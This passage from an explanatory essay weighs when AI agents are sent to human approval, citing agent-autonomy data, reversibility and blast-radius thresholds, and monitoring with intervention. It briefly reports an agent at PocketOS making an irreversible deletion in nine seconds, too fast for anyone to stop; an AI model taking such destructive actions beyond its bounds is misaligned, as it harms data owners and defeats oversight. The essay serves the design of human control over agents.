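If an answer takes five minutes, asking about the setting isn't worthwhile even with a very careful reviewer. Asking about the deletion is worthwhile with a fresh reviewer, even one who misses five mistakes in six, but not with a tired one, because the expected time saved is then less than the wait. The study's rates may not apply to outages, but reviewers probably still miss more mistakes when they are tired. Asking about every setting change adds a delay each time and tires the person who will have to judge the deletion.

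Downtime is only part of the cost. If a wrong deletion would destroy records for good, asking can be worth a much longer wait.

### Asking about fewer actions

If agents asked only about actions that are hard to undo, people would get far fewer requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask about eight of every 1,000 calls, few enough for a person to read each request.

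In the same data, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. That is an upper bound, because the model that classified the calls sometimes wrongly labeled them as having human involvement. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, so an operations agent might have a much larger share of irreversible actions. Anthropic also had no reliable way to tell real actions from tests.

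The rule also needs a sensible definition of "hard to undo". A rule based only on reversibility would send every restart to a person but let the agent shut a service down by cutting its replicas to zero. Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points* advises owners to match an agent's autonomy to blast radius and legal requirements as well as reversibility. An owner could then let the agent restart a few replicas when there is spare capacity, but require approval to restart all of them at once, reduce capacity below what current traffic needs, or destroy data. The choice of thresholds matters as much as the principle, since GuardedAct applies a similar rule and still sent 35% of its actions to people.

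Requiring approval only for some actions does only part of what is needed to keep approval from becoming a formality. People should pay more attention to each request when there are fewer, but a dangerous action wrongly classed as not needing approval runs without any review. That is a reason to have software sort actions by type and current conditions instead of asking the model whether its own action is risky.

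For the other actions, people can watch and step in. Users seem to move towards this with practice. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since approvals slow its product down, but the rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

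Having a person watch the agent works only if the action is slow enough to stop. An engineer who sees errors rise during a gradual restart can halt it while most of the old replicas are still running. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody could have intervened. For fast and permanent actions, the options are to ask first, delay the effect, or block the action.

The owner also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. An agent that asks to delete a volume should take silence as a refusal. But if a program is corrupting customer records and the on-call engineer is asleep, the agent might reasonably stop the program after a few minutes and keep trying to wake somebody, provided the owner has authorised the stop in advance.
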